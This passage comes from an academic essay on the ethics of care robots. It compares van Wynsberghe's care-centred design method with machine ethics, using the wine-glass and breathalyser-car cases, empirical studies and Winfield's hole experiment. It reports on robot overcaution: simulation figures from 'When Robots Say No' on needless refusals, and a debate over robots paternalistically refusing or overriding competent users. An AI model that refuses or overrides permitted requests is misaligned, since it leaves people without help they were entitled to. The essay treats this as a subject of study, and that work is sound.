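The wee-bot is plausible because taking the sample can be separated from the rest of the nurse's contact with the child. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe develop this idea into what they call the nature-of-activities approach. They distinguish goal-directed activities, which people do mainly for a result, such as driving to get somewhere, from practice-oriented activities, which people do mainly for their own sake, such as meeting friends for a drink. Most care is a mixture of the two. They argue that a robot may take over the goal-directed part of an activity as long as the practice-oriented part stays with people.

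Lifting is harder to divide, because the nurse builds trust while moving the patient from bed to wheelchair. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that people can legitimately see lifting in different ways. Some patients see it as transport and may prefer a machine, while others value the contact with a carer. The two would generally leave the choice to the patient, although a nursing home's rules and routines limit how far it can accommodate individual wishes. They add that people who do not want a robot must have a real chance of getting a human. That chance is harder to guarantee once a home has paid for the robots.

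This complicates the verdict in favour of HAL. If the patient's own view of lifting matters this much, no single machine will suit every patient in a nursing home. Somebody has to find out what each patient wants, and that can only happen after the designers have finished.

### How far is the design objection hers?

The complaint that machine ethics has little connection to design practice fits this method well, but van Wynsberghe's 2013 work supports only part of it. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* aims to bridge a gap, but the gap is between roboticists and robot ethicists, the people in her own field. *Designing Robots for Care* cites more than forty works, none of them by the Andersons or by Wallach and Allen, so it can hardly be a sustained critique of machine ethics. The 2013 evidence of her views on moral reasoning inside the robot is mostly indirect. The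 wee-bot leaves the responsible decisions to a nurse, which shows that van Wynsberghe thought a robot could be ethically designed without such reasoning, but not that she thought the reasoning was always a mistake.

In 2016, van Wynsberghe explicitly placed CCVSD in robot ethics and distinguished it from machine ethics. She mentioned doubts about whether a robot could be a moral agent, but did not argue for them. In the same article, she looked forward to robots with enough artificial intelligence to notice and respond to changes in a person's needs, and called this the most interesting case for her method. In 2018, van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticized machine ethics directly, rejecting the reasons for building artificial moral agents rather than objecting to the distance between machine ethicists and engineers.

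The full charge, that machine ethics is remote from design, is therefore an inference from van Wynsberghe's method, and it needs qualifying. The Andersons had EthEl running on a real robot by 2010, while the wee-bot exists only on paper. If the charge holds, it is because researchers in machine ethics have mostly started from a dilemma and a principle rather than from a hospital ward, as van Wynsberghe does.

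### What designers should do when care values conflict

A designer who has followed all six steps may still not know what to recommend. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, attribute this to van Wynsberghe's distrust of general principles, which she takes from Tronto. They would add two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, which they call "orientative", meaning that they guide conduct without dictating particular acts. A robot would start from these principles and then adjust its behaviour according to the approval and disapproval of the people around it.

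This settles little, as the wine example shows. Autonomy favours bringing the fourth glass, vulnerability counts against it, and Pirni and colleagues insist that neither principle has priority, even in an extreme conflict. A robot that learned from its user's approval would presumably learn to bring the glass. Pirni and colleagues also discuss CCVSD as a bottom-up way of programming moral robots, although in van Wynsberghe's method the designers do the moral thinking. Van Wynsberghe could reply that she never ruled out principles. In 2016 she wrote that roles and relationships are only the starting point, and that people must then weigh duties and consequences to decide what is right, but she did not explain how to weigh them.

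Kozlovski explains why it is difficult to weigh van Wynsberghe's four elements against each other. Suppose a robot lifts patients more safely than a nurse can but leaves them alone with a machine. The robot is better than the nurse on competence but worse on attentiveness. All four elements are fundamental, so none outranks the others, and there is no common unit for adding them up. More detail about the ward and the patient may help, but it will not always be enough to decide which option is better.

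Kozlovski's remedy comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if neither is better but they are not equally good. Someone deciding whether to marry or stay single may be in this position, and it would be odd to toss a coin. Chang thinks that when a person's existing reasons don't settle such a choice, the person can create a new reason by committing to an option. A group can do the same, and Kozlovski suggests that the people affected by a design should make this commitment. For instance, the residents and staff of a nursing home might decide that theirs is a place where people, rather than robots, lift residents.

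This is a sensible account of how a home could choose between two good robots, but it applies only once everyone agrees that neither robot is better, and people often disagree about that. Philosophers also dispute whether parity exists at all. Van Wynsberghe has a more practical reply in HAL, which adds strength without removing the nurse. Designers who start early enough can sometimes resolve a conflict by inventing a new option. For the conflicts that remain, the Andersons' method in machine ethics at least produces a ranking that other people can inspect, which van Wynsberghe's approach does not.

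### The carers' emotional work

Better decisions by designers would not satisfy Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024), whose concern in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* is what robots do to paid carers. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings as part of a job, and her main example was flight attendants. Nurses and care assistants often find this part of the work the most rewarding. Liedo and colleagues argue that employers can exploit that satisfaction, because devoted staff will put up with bad conditions. The nurses who collected toxic urine without protection did so out of commitment to their patients.

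The wee-bot would remove that danger. But Liedo and colleagues fear that a hospital could present the robot as its contribution to good care and change nothing else. They borrow Tronto's phrase "privileged irresponsibility" to describe how people excuse themselves from the work of caring by pointing to something else they have provided.

They also cite James Wright's study of a Japanese nursing home for people with dementia that tried Paro, a robot seal. The residents seemed happy with it, but the staff had to supervise it constantly and deal with the jealousy, fear and excessive attachment it aroused. Nobody recognised this as extra work. The study shows that a robot can please residents and still add to the carers' work, though one nursing home cannot show how common the problem is.

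CCVSD can address part of this objection. A researcher who watched Paro in use at step 4 would see the jealousy and the supervision, and could recommend more staff time at step 6. Liedo and colleagues agree that the method is useful for design. However, it cannot make the employer follow the recommendation. Tronto later added a fifth phase of care, "caring with", which concerns how a society divides the work of caring. Van Wynsberghe's framework leaves this phase out, but including it would at least prompt designers to ask who benefits from the time a robot saves. Proponents of ethical reasoning in robots face the same question, since a robot that handles refusals of medication could also become a reason to employ fewer nurses.

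### Putting the method into practice

Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott describe CCVSD as influential, but for years it mainly influenced other frameworks. In 2024, Ralf Vetter and colleagues reported that they knew of no empirical study that had followed it, and gave this as their reason for trying it. For *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, they accompanied seven care workers in Austria for four to eight hours each and interviewed six. They also turned van Wynsberghe's components into a set of cards, which care workers and residents discussed in pairs.

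The care workers often said that good care depends on the person and the activity, which supports van Wynsberghe's emphasis on context. Her four elements played a smaller part. Vetter and colleagues let the participants define good care for themselves, and one of the five resulting themes was how care workers look after themselves, which Tronto's original elements do not obviously cover. Only three residents took part, and the workshops were unsuitable for people with moderate or severe dementia. The team then wrote six short fictional scenes about robots in care but did not build a robot, so the study tests the method's early steps much more than its later ones.

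Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, took the method into a robotics company. In this master's thesis in mechanical engineering at Delft, Nicolas Landuyt worked on software that controls how a mobile robot, the PAL Tiago, moves around people. He ran into three problems:

- Interviews with 19 engineers and carers showed that the two groups meant different things by the same care values. Landuyt drew up a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints.
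- CCVSD goes from describing a robot to describing the practice with the robot in it, and skips the stage at which engineers develop the technology. Landuyt added that stage, so that engineers would record their technical trade-offs as ethical decisions and not leave them as unexamined defaults.
- When 20 care receivers, carers and managers compared the robot's behaviours, they judged identical behaviour differently depending on the care setting.

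The engineers said that Landuyt's tools helped them organise what they already partly knew. This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one company and one function of one robot, and the participants judged how the robot moved, not whether anyone received better care. Landuyt also found that CCVSD itself lacked the tools engineers need to use it, which makes it harder to contrast a practical design method with an impractical machine ethics.

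The missing development stage also matters because it is when designers decide how the robot will trade one value against another while it operates. The ethical decisions that Landuyt found hidden in the software included the weights in the function that scores the robot's possible movements. An engineer sets these weights in advance, and they take effect whenever the robot decides how to pass someone in a corridor. The robot does not represent them as moral considerations, so it remains an implicit ethical agent. Still, choosing them is much the same problem that machine ethicists work on.

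### Combining design with ethics at run time

If people in different settings judge the same behaviour differently, designers can adjust each robot to its setting or let the robot adjust itself. Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister's Values in Motion Design takes the second approach. Designers fix some values in advance, and the robot balances others during use according to what matters to each patient. Poulsen and Burmeister agree with van Wynsberghe that much of a robot's ethics belongs in its design, but they deny that all of it does.

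Poulsen's autonomous wheelchair illustrates the division, but it is a weak example of moral reasoning because the user chooses the speed and the designer sets the safety limit, so the chair has almost nothing left to decide. His concern about lonely patients provides a better example. Designers can program a companion robot never to follow anyone into the bathroom, but they cannot know in advance whether a resident who has said nothing all evening wants company or to be left alone.

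Poulsen's study with 102 participants examined acceptance and usability, not good care in van Wynsberghe's sense. A fair test of good care would follow patients long enough to see whether the robot's adjustments matched what the patients wanted and whether patients could correct its mistakes.

Other proponents combine design and run-time ethics differently. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) offers a procedure for designing the software that will make the robot's ethical decisions, rather than a set of fixed moral standards. *Machine ethics in care* considers whether a care robot should act as its user's "moral avatar" to strengthen the user's autonomy when no human carer is supervising. An avatar would suit the patient who sees lifting as transport and doesn't want the carers involved. It fits less well with attentiveness, because a good carer sometimes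 notices a need that the patient has overlooked, whereas an avatar of the wine drinker would probably bring the fourth glass without comment.

A team could use van Wynsberghe's six steps to evaluate a robot that reasons about ethics. At step 3, the team would list weighing duties among the robot's capabilities. It could then describe the same patient's day with a nurse who brings the tablets, with EthEl, and with a robot that reports every refusal to a nurse, and compare the three. EthEl would take over some of the nurse's attentiveness and responsibility, since it keeps track of the missed dose and decides when to tell the doctor. Responsiveness would suffer, because the patient can refuse the tablet, but their reason for refusing doesn't affect what EthEl does. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, but the nurse might be the best option in a well-staffed home, and EthEl in a flat that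 no nurse visits for days.

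## Can a robot apply a principle correctly in a delicate social situation?

The worry about misapplied principles is most serious when a robot looks after someone in a flat nobody visits, because it has no colleague to ask when a principle seems not to fit. The robot could reason well, follow a good principle exactly and still harm the person it should protect.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again. Most people would agree that the robot ought to refuse. Their other cases are much less obvious, such as what a robot should do about a fourth glass of wine, or what a car should do when a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner. They worry that a robot that polices its own use will restrict its user's freedom. They also hold that anyone who wants robots to take part in such decisions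 must be able to say very clearly how a good robot differs from a bad one.

### Two cases and three kinds of robot

A robot could follow a fixed rule, add up expected benefits and harms, or weigh prima facie duties. Each method needs different facts.

| Case | Method | What the machine does | Fact it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Fixed rule: no more than three glasses | Refuses | How much the person has drunk |
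| Wine | Weighing consequences | Brings the glass if the likely pleasure exceeds the likely harm | Medicines, and the risk of a fall |
| Wine | Weighing duties | Brings the glass unless it would do harm and the choice is impaired | Whether three glasses have clouded the person's judgement |
| Car | Fixed rule: no driving after drinking | Stays off | Alcohol in the breath |
| Car | Weighing consequences | Starts if staying is more dangerous than driving | The danger from the partner, the risk of a crash, other ways out |
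| Car | Weighing duties | Starts if the duty to help her outweighs the duty to protect others | That she is fleeing, and how the two duties compare |

A limit of three glasses of wine is easy to program, but the robot knows only about the glasses it has poured. The user's daughter may have opened a bottle at lunch. The limit also treats three small glasses over a long dinner the same as three large ones in an hour. A rule to fetch whatever the user asks for doesn't require this information, but a robot following it would keep serving a user who had already drunk nine glasses.

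A robot that adds up consequences is very sensitive to its estimates. On the scale of the Andersons' utilitarian program, the fourth glass scored 0.4 when the chance of a bad fall was 0.2. If the person's medical record listed sleeping tablets, that chance might rise to 0.5. The total would then drop to −0.2 (0.8 − 2 × 0.5), which would reverse the decision.

A robot that weighs duties has to recognise impaired judgement, because under the principle the Andersons' program learned from medical cases, what it should do depends on whether the person's judgement is impaired. Slurred speech could come from the wine, an old stroke or missing dentures. A carer who had known the person for years would probably know the cause.

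In the case of the car, the fixed rule works as its designers intended. The breathalyser correctly detects that the woman is over the limit, and the engine stays off. Suppose the car compared consequences instead. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that her partner will kill her if she stays, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that she will crash and kill two other people if she drives, then staying means 0.05 expected deaths and driving means 0.002, so the car should start. If the danger from her partner is only 1 in 1,000, driving is the worse option. The arithmetic is simple, but a breath sensor provides none of the numbers it requires.

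A car that weighed duties would compare a duty to help the woman escape with a duty not to endanger other people on the road. The principle learned from medical refusals would not help, because it concerns harm to the patient, not to strangers. Ethicists might agree on enough new cases for the car to learn a better principle. But the car would still need to detect that the woman was running from someone, and without that fact it would stay off whichever method it used. She could tell the car by pressing an emergency button, but the button would also work for any other drunk driver, including the partner if he wanted to follow her.

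### Five kinds of error

A sound principle can lead to a wrong action in at least five ways:

- A missing fact: the robot brings the wine because nobody has told it about the sleeping tablets.
- A misread situation: the robot refuses the fourth glass, which the user wanted for a neighbour who has just come in.
- Wrong weights: the robot knows everything relevant, but gives safety so much weight that an adult can never have a fourth glass at home.
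- An unforeseen exception: whoever wrote the rule against starting for a drunk driver did not think of a driver in danger.
- A mistaken view of the robot's role: a robot bought to carry things for someone with a bad hip behaves like a nurse.

Wrong weights and unforeseen exceptions are faults in how the principle was built. Missing facts and misread situations would also mislead a human carer, with or without principles, so they are not faults in the principle. They may still be the more common problem for robots, which know less about the household than a carer does.

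The car has two of these errors, and fixing only one would still leave it off. To start, it would need both a rule with an exception for people in danger and a way to detect the danger, such as hearing the quarrel. Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from people who address one kind of error as if it were the only one.

### Asking the doctor, or staying out

In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons treat the wine case as the sort of conflict between duties that their learned principles should resolve. They would also involve the patient's doctor. She might tell the robot to contact her if the patient drinks more than a certain amount within a set number of hours, because this could mean that he is becoming depressed or could interact dangerously with his medicines. The robot would then call the doctor instead of bringing the drink.

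This is a good answer to missing facts, provided that the doctor has thought of them. But once she has set the limit, the robot has little left to weigh and in practice follows her fixed rule. The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the Andersons' own medical principle, under which a fully autonomous choice prevails even when the stakes are high. Under that principle, a patient who understood the risks and still wanted the wine would get it, but the instruction would have the robot call his doctor instead.

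The Andersons' policy of leaving contested decisions to people avoids wrong weights, and it works if a person can take over. But in the case of the fleeing woman, somebody still has to decide what the car does in the meantime. If the lock stays on until ethicists agree, the effect on her is the same as if her case had been weighed and rejected. Similarly, a robot that leaves the decision about the wine to others still either brings the glass or doesn't while it waits.

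### What is the robot for?

Erica Neely thinks the wine case is unclear mainly because nobody has said what the robot is for. In Poulsen and colleagues, she borrows Aristotle's idea that a good thing is one that performs its function well. The best knife for butter is a poor one for butchering a deer. If the robot merely extends its owner's reach, like the grabbers people use for high shelves, it should bring the wine. A grabber works the same way on a sock as on a syringe of heroin, and Neely doubts that anyone would want it to do otherwise. If the robot's task is to look after the person's health, it should probably refuse. In her view, someone who has agreed to have such a robot has implicitly agreed to some paternalism.

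Neely's reply addresses mistaken roles, but she acknowledges its limits. Patients may refuse treatment, so even a care robot cannot always overrule them. In palliative care, where the aim is comfort, the harm to the patient's health might hardly matter. She therefore thinks a care robot could benefit from moral reasoning, which would let it consider both points.

Neely relies too heavily on prior consent. A person who accepts a robot for help with tablets and shopping has not obviously agreed to let it refuse drinks, and often a relative or a hospital chose the machine. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, opposes paternalism much more firmly, arguing that home care robots should never act paternalistically toward competent older adults. She examines ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a robot that helps older people who live independently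 and helps monitor their health. Such a robot has both of Neely's functions, so its purpose alone does not settle what it should do about the wine. On Liedo's view, it should bring the glass and might at most mention the sleeping tablets. It is hard to see why it should do anything else, since few people would want a robot to question a forty-year-old's fourth glass.

Many people think it matters who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, with 325 responses. The poll described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking, and Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who has had a stroke and asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody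 else owned it. Almost half of those who said the patient's own robot should always obey said that a robot owned by somebody else never should.

Yet when asked directly whether ownership should make a difference, respondents split evenly. They may not have noticed how much it had affected their answers, or they may have taken ownership as a sign of the robot's purpose. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another suggested that the patient and doctor go through the programming together. The poll probably attracted people already interested in robots, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. Still, a robot that didn't know the arrangement under which it came to Emma's home would lack information that many people consider relevant, even if it knew everything about her health.

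### Machines that should never decide

In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen responds to the breathalyser case by arguing that such a device should not reason morally at all. Its central purpose is to keep everyone safe, he argues, and if it could make moral decisions, it might face a dilemma in which either choice could do harm. He also thinks that theories such as utilitarianism are a poor way to program morality, so he does not have to defend either of the cars that van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine.

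This protects the public from a device that gives the wrong weight to an excuse. It doesn't help the woman, because her case is still an exception that nobody foresaw. Poulsen would have to say that we must accept cases like hers to have a lock that nobody can talk their way past. That position is defensible, and people already take it towards many safety devices, but it means accepting that a fixed rule will sometimes do a serious wrong.

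In the wine case, he proposes that designers make the robot always rank intrinsic care values, such as wellbeing, above extrinsic ones, such as pleasure. A permanent ranking risks weighting these values wrongly. If the drink counts only as pleasure, wellbeing always outweighs it, even on the patient's last evening in a hospice. But if the drink can also count towards wellbeing, the ranking no longer decides the case, and somebody has to judge what the drink means to this patient.

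### Is a device without ethics any better?

Formosa and Ryan compare the robot with the alternatives. They ask whether a car that cannot consider ethical issues, and simply refuses to start if it detects enough alcohol, is really better than one that can adapt and try to judge what is right. In the wine example, they imagine a relative in the robot's place. The relative would usually agree to the woman's request, depending on how drunk she already was, because we do not normally override people's choices just to maximise their health. Formosa and Ryan add that many people know little about the relevant principles or how to weigh them, so a robot guided by expert judgement could do at least as well.

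Comparing the robot with a device that has no moral reasoning is fair, and it is the best reply to complaints about weights and exceptions, because such a device gets those wrong too. But the comparison does not always favour the robot that reasons. Suppose that one in every 1,000 drivers the lock stops is fleeing violence. Suppose also that a more discerning car recognises such an emergency nine times in ten, and mistakes an ordinary drunk driver for someone in danger only one time in twenty. It would usually start for the woman, but also for about 50 of the other 999 drivers. With the invented risks used earlier, those 50 journeys would cause about 0.1 expected deaths, and the rescue would prevent about 0.04. The plain lock would do better overall, although it fails the person with the strongest claim.

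The wine case is more promising for Formosa and Ryan. Wrongly bringing or refusing a glass usually does little harm, and the person can complain and ask again. Reasonable exceptions are also common, whereas few drivers stopped by a lock are escaping from someone. A care robot that sometimes misjudges a request for wine could therefore still be better than one with a three-glass limit. It would be harder to show that such a robot is better than one that always brings the glass and mentions the tablets.

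### Judgement that no rule captures

These replies all assume that a principle will give the right answer, given the right facts, purpose and weights. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey doubts that current robots can meet those conditions. She argues that moral competence matters precisely in situations that are ambiguous, have no single correct answer and require an understanding of the people involved. A robot that stops someone from walking into a hole has to understand its physical surroundings, but one that serves drinks has to understand a social situation to decide whom to serve and what behaviour to accept.

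Sharkey also separates social robots from programs that give medical advice. Such a program receives information that people have already interpreted, whereas a robot has to interpret the situation itself, from its sensors, while it is still going on. On her account, a duty to prevent harm is of little use to a machine that cannot tell what would harm a particular person. This objection applies with some force to the Andersons' medical adviser, because a human made the delicate judgement of whether a patient's refusal was fully autonomous before the program began its work.

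She uses the psychologist Bertram Malle's list of what moral competence requires: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thought and feeling, moral decision and action, and the ability to communicate about all of it. She finds no machine that comes close, and she does not expect one soon, partly because human morality may have grown out of the biology of attachment and care. She concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that need moral understanding and use them freely elsewhere.

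Sharkey wrote this in 2017, before robots ran on large language models, so her survey of what machines can do is out of date. Her account of what the task demands holds up much better. Her biological argument is weaker, since it explains how humans came to care about one another but does not show that a machine must develop the same way to recognise that someone is frightened. Following her conclusion and keeping the robot out may also leave a person who has no visitors without help.

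Sison and Redín make a more general argument, based on Aristotle, that judging an action means considering what the agent does, with what intention and in what circumstances. They argue that rules can settle only what the agent does, chiefly by forbidding some acts, such as torture, whatever the reason. Judging intention and circumstances takes practical wisdom, which they describe as doing the right thing in the right way. Their example, from Aristotle, is people in a shipwreck who throw their belongings overboard to save their lives, which nobody in their right mind would otherwise do. The woman's drive is likewise reckless in itself and reasonable only because of the circumstances.

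Sison and Redín argue that a machine cannot have practical wisdom because it cannot act outside the rules it has been given. They classify what machines do as production, like making a chair. People can judge a chair by a codified standard, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine made it. But whether an act is generous depends on the motive, so giving to the poor as a publicity stunt is not generous.

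Much of this objection concerns whether a robot could deserve moral credit, but part of it concerns how the robot behaves. If people judge a machine's work by a codified standard, and nobody can codify what is right in delicate situations, then nobody can specify in advance what the robot should do in them. That would be a serious problem even for a designer who didn't care about the robot's intentions.

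### Learning judgement from cases

Proponents answer that a robot can learn judgement without anyone first writing it down. Formosa and Ryan think morality may turn out to be like the board game Go, in which programs have become expert players even though people struggle to state rules for expert play. Malle, who considers human norms too subtle and dependent on context to program directly, suggests that robots could learn them from novels, films and conversations, and by checking their conclusions with people.

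Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison tried a small version of this in 2015. They collected stories from the public about getting a drug from a pharmacy and taking it home, and used them to map which steps could properly follow one another. A simulated character received a reward for each step that fitted the map and a penalty for each one that did not. It learned to obtain the drug without stealing it, although nobody had given it a rule against theft. But the researchers had chosen the situation and designed the rewards, and avoiding theft requires little social delicacy.

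Learning from cases weakens Sison and Redín's argument. They say that a machine can only follow its algorithm, which is also true of a trained network. But the network's algorithm consists of arithmetic on numbers set during training, and it need not contain any rule of conduct. The machine is therefore not necessarily limited to moral rules that somebody has codified.

One weakness of the comparison with Go is that, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins say, a moral decision is not a game with a win or a loss. A Go program can learn from the results of millions of games, but a robot that refuses to serve a user a glass of wine gets no such result. The user may be annoyed but better off, or content but worse off, and ethicists may disagree about whether the user's mood or welfare matters more. The robot can learn to agree with the people who judged its training cases, but its judgement will then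 be no better than theirs.

Robots can also misapply principles in rare situations. If the training cases include no drivers fleeing violence, the car is unlikely to treat this woman differently from other drunk drivers. More cases would not help the Andersons' programs handle a consideration that fits none of the listed duties. A large network could take in far more of the situation, but it might have no principle to cite when the user asked why there was no wine, so its makers would lose much of the appeal of explicit principles. Proponents who rely on networks to answer the misapplication objection have partly stopped defending built-in principles.

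Some critics also expect a moral decision-maker to learn from its mistakes. Keith Miller and colleagues, writing about an early robot of Winfield's, argue that ethical decisions require openness to self-doubt, so that the machine can reconsider what it did. A carer who refused the wine and saw how upset the person was might come back with a small glass. In the Andersons' medical work, the principle can change only when the ethicists add a case that contradicts it, so somebody would have to notice that the person was upset and report it.

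### How people judge robots that obey, refuse or override

Experiments can measure what people would accept from a robot, though not whether the robot acted rightly. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compares AI that ensures moral rules are followed with AI that makes moral decisions. In its fifth study, the average preference for AI was 46.89 among the 153 participants who considered compliance and 34.47 among the 149 who considered decision-making, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for participants' existing attitudes to AI.

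Among the reasons participants gave, 52% of the decision-making group said that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex to leave to a machine, compared with 33% of the compliance group. AI's lack of ulterior motives came up in 35% of answers about compliance and 18% of answers about decisions. The study concerns AI in general, but if the result carries over to care robots, people would be more comfortable with a robot that enforces a doctor's limit on alcohol than with one that decides for itself. However, the breathalyser only enforces a rule, and that is what traps the woman. People who generally prefer rule-keeping machines may change their minds when they consider a case like hers.

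Studies of care are closer to the wine case. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, with 2,150 participants in total, about a scenario in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot, and either obeys or respects the patient's wishes. People preferred nurses who respected the patient's wishes, whether human or robot. They also accepted forced medication more readily from a human than from a robot. These results held when the researchers varied how competent the nurse was, whether the patient died afterwards and whether the supervision was fully automated.

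Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders to uphold principles such as personal autonomy. This gives the Andersons some support, because a robot that only follows a doctor's orders would have given the injection. But a simple rule against ever using force on a patient would have satisfied the participants equally well, without the robot having to weigh duties. The team also interviewed 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, and found that autonomy and trust were central to their worries about robots.

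Respecting a patient's autonomy can make a carer seem less trustworthy. *Ethics 4.0* reports a 2023 experiment in which Arriaga and her co-authors randomly assigned 524 people to one of eight stories about a patient who refuses medication. The stories varied whether the carer was a human or a robot, whether the carer stressed the benefits of taking the medication or the dangers of not taking it, and whether the carer respected the refusal or put the patient's health first. Participants found respecting the refusal more morally acceptable and saw carers who did so as warmer, but they saw carers who overrode the patient as more competent and trustworthy. These patterns held for both human and robot carers.

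A company that tested its robot by asking customers how much they trusted it could therefore end up with one that overrides people, even though the same customers think overriding is wrong. The two experiments had different results on whether people hold robots to a stricter standard than humans. The use of force may explain the difference, since being held down by a machine is more alarming than having one insist. Neither experiment included a robot that only declines to fetch something, which interferes much less than giving someone a drug.

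A robot can also refuse too often. In simulations for *When Robots Say No* (2025), robots received commands, some of them risky. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%, and a second, which refused commands above a certain level of risk, had a rate of 25.8%. A third robot, trained by reward and penalty, reached 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, while the second refused 10.6 times. Only 78% of the third robot's refusals were justified, compared with 91% of the second's, so it made roughly four needless refusals per episode instead of one.

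These figures measure the needless refusals that caution causes, and in someone's home such a refusal could mean not bringing them a glass of wine. In the simulation, it is already settled which commands are unsafe, whereas people disagree about whether serving a fourth glass is unsafe. The same project put ten written scenarios to 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. All ten involved a clearly risky request, so they did not cover doubtful ones either.

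The experiments also leave out the robot's hardest task, which is interpreting the situation. Participants learn from the stories that the patient is refusing and what the doctor has ordered. A robot at the bedside would have to work out whether a patient who turns her head away is refusing the tablet or has not heard the question.

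## How crude are the ethical controls of robots, and is that changing?

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports the best-known experiment with an ethical robot. The experimenters marked one patch of floor as a hole, used other small robots as stand-ins for people, and programmed the ethical robot to keep them from falling in. This setup left the robot very little to interpret. Much of the case that ethical controls are crude goes back to the experiment's results.

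### The robot and the hole

The rescuing robot had its own destination. It also had a "consequence engine", a forerunner of the Ethical Layer. Winfield explained on Robohub that every half second the engine simulated about 30 possible next actions and their consequences. The engine only blocked actions that it rated as bad and did not steer the robot. The programmers decided what counted as bad.

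In the paper's worked example, each action gets two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (in the hole). Suppose a person is walking towards the hole. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it drives straight on, both fall in and score 10. If it moves into the person's path, they collide and each scores 4. When the robot's choice makes no difference to the person, it takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the person, so here it moves into the person's path.

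This worked with one stand-in. The robot left its route and got between the stand-in and the hole. It did much worse when two stand-ins headed for the hole at once. New Scientist reported in September 2014 that both fell in on 14 of 33 runs. On the other runs, the robot saved one, and occasionally both. It had no rule about which to save first, and it repeated the whole comparison every half second, so a small change in position could reverse its choice and make it turn back.

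The press reported this as a case of a robot paralysed by a moral dilemma. The computer scientists Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky replied in 2017 that it was misleading to say the robot had made ethical decisions, and that it needed more capability rather than more ethics. They seem right about this failure. The two stand-ins were identical, so it made no moral difference which one the robot saved. A faster robot, or one that stuck to its first choice, would probably have saved at least one of them more often. Speed would help less if one stand-in had represented a child and the other an adult, because someone would then have to decide whether that difference mattered.

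Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that his team had set out to test a consequence engine and ended up with a "minimally ethical robot". He claimed that even a minimally ethical robot could be useful, but not that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

### Five laboratory demonstrations

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Two years later Winfield and colleagues counted five. The additions included Briggs and Scheutz's robot, which declines harmful instructions, and one by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, which guards a prisoner of war and has to decide whether to hit back when the prisoner attacks it. The guard robot's program contains a logic of forbidden, permitted and obligatory actions. In 2015 Winfield had written on Robohub that it was much harder to think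 how to build a robot that follows duties than one that estimates consequences. Bringsjord's robot did follow duties, though only in this kind of scenario.

The remaining addition comes closest to care. Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti built a robot that monitors a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It can detect how loudly the patient is speaking, whether the patient has stood up to leave, and whether the adviser has asked the patient to take a medicine. In one of its four test scenarios, it warns the adviser that the patient has reacted badly to that medicine before, which is useful but is something a pharmacy's computer could also do.

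Winfield and colleagues say that all five projects had very limited ethics and took place in constrained laboratory settings. But they reject the complaint that such robots are merely "safety plus" machines. They argue that if you stop a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement, you keep her safe but also do something morally good, because you act out of care for her. A robot has no intentions, they say, but it embodies the good intentions of its designers. The same argument would apply to a kettle with a circuit-breaker, whose designer also meant well, so good intentions behind a machine cannot distinguish an explicit ethical agent from an implicit one.

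The word "crude" covers several faults in these early systems:

- **Perception:** The 2014 robot did not have to recognise a danger, because the experimenters had marked it. In the later shell game, overhead cameras tracked everyone's position.
- **Prediction of people:** The stand-ins were robots on a simple course. A person might stop, argue or walk round the rescuer.
- **Options:** The 2014 robot chose among about 30 movements. It could not call out a warning.
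- **Values:** The scores measured physical danger, or distance from the wrong button. Privacy, dignity and the wish to be left alone had no effect on them.

The Andersons' robots scored more values than Winfield's did, but a doctor had to enter most of the facts. Five ethicists who judged the principles from GenEth also disagreed on some subjects, with agreement ranging from 75% to 100%. Winfield and colleagues note that the ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is close to the decision EthEl makes about a tablet.

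### Robots that choose actions with a language model

Many robots in laboratories, and some on sale, now use a large language model to decide what to do. In SayCan, an early example, the designers list the actions the robot can perform and describe each in words. The language model computes how likely each description is as a continuation of the user's instruction, and a second program estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each action. The robot multiplies the two probabilities and takes the action with the highest product.

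Suppose the person in the wine example asks for a fourth glass. The language model might give "bring the wine" a probability of 0.6 and "bring a glass of water" 0.3. If the robot would succeed at either nine times in ten, multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.27, so it brings the wine, although nobody has scored either action for harm or autonomy. If the request mentions sleeping tablets, the probability of bringing the wine may fall because of patterns in the model's training text. These patterns give the robot a much wider range of considerations than a consequence engine had, but also whatever prejudices the text contains.

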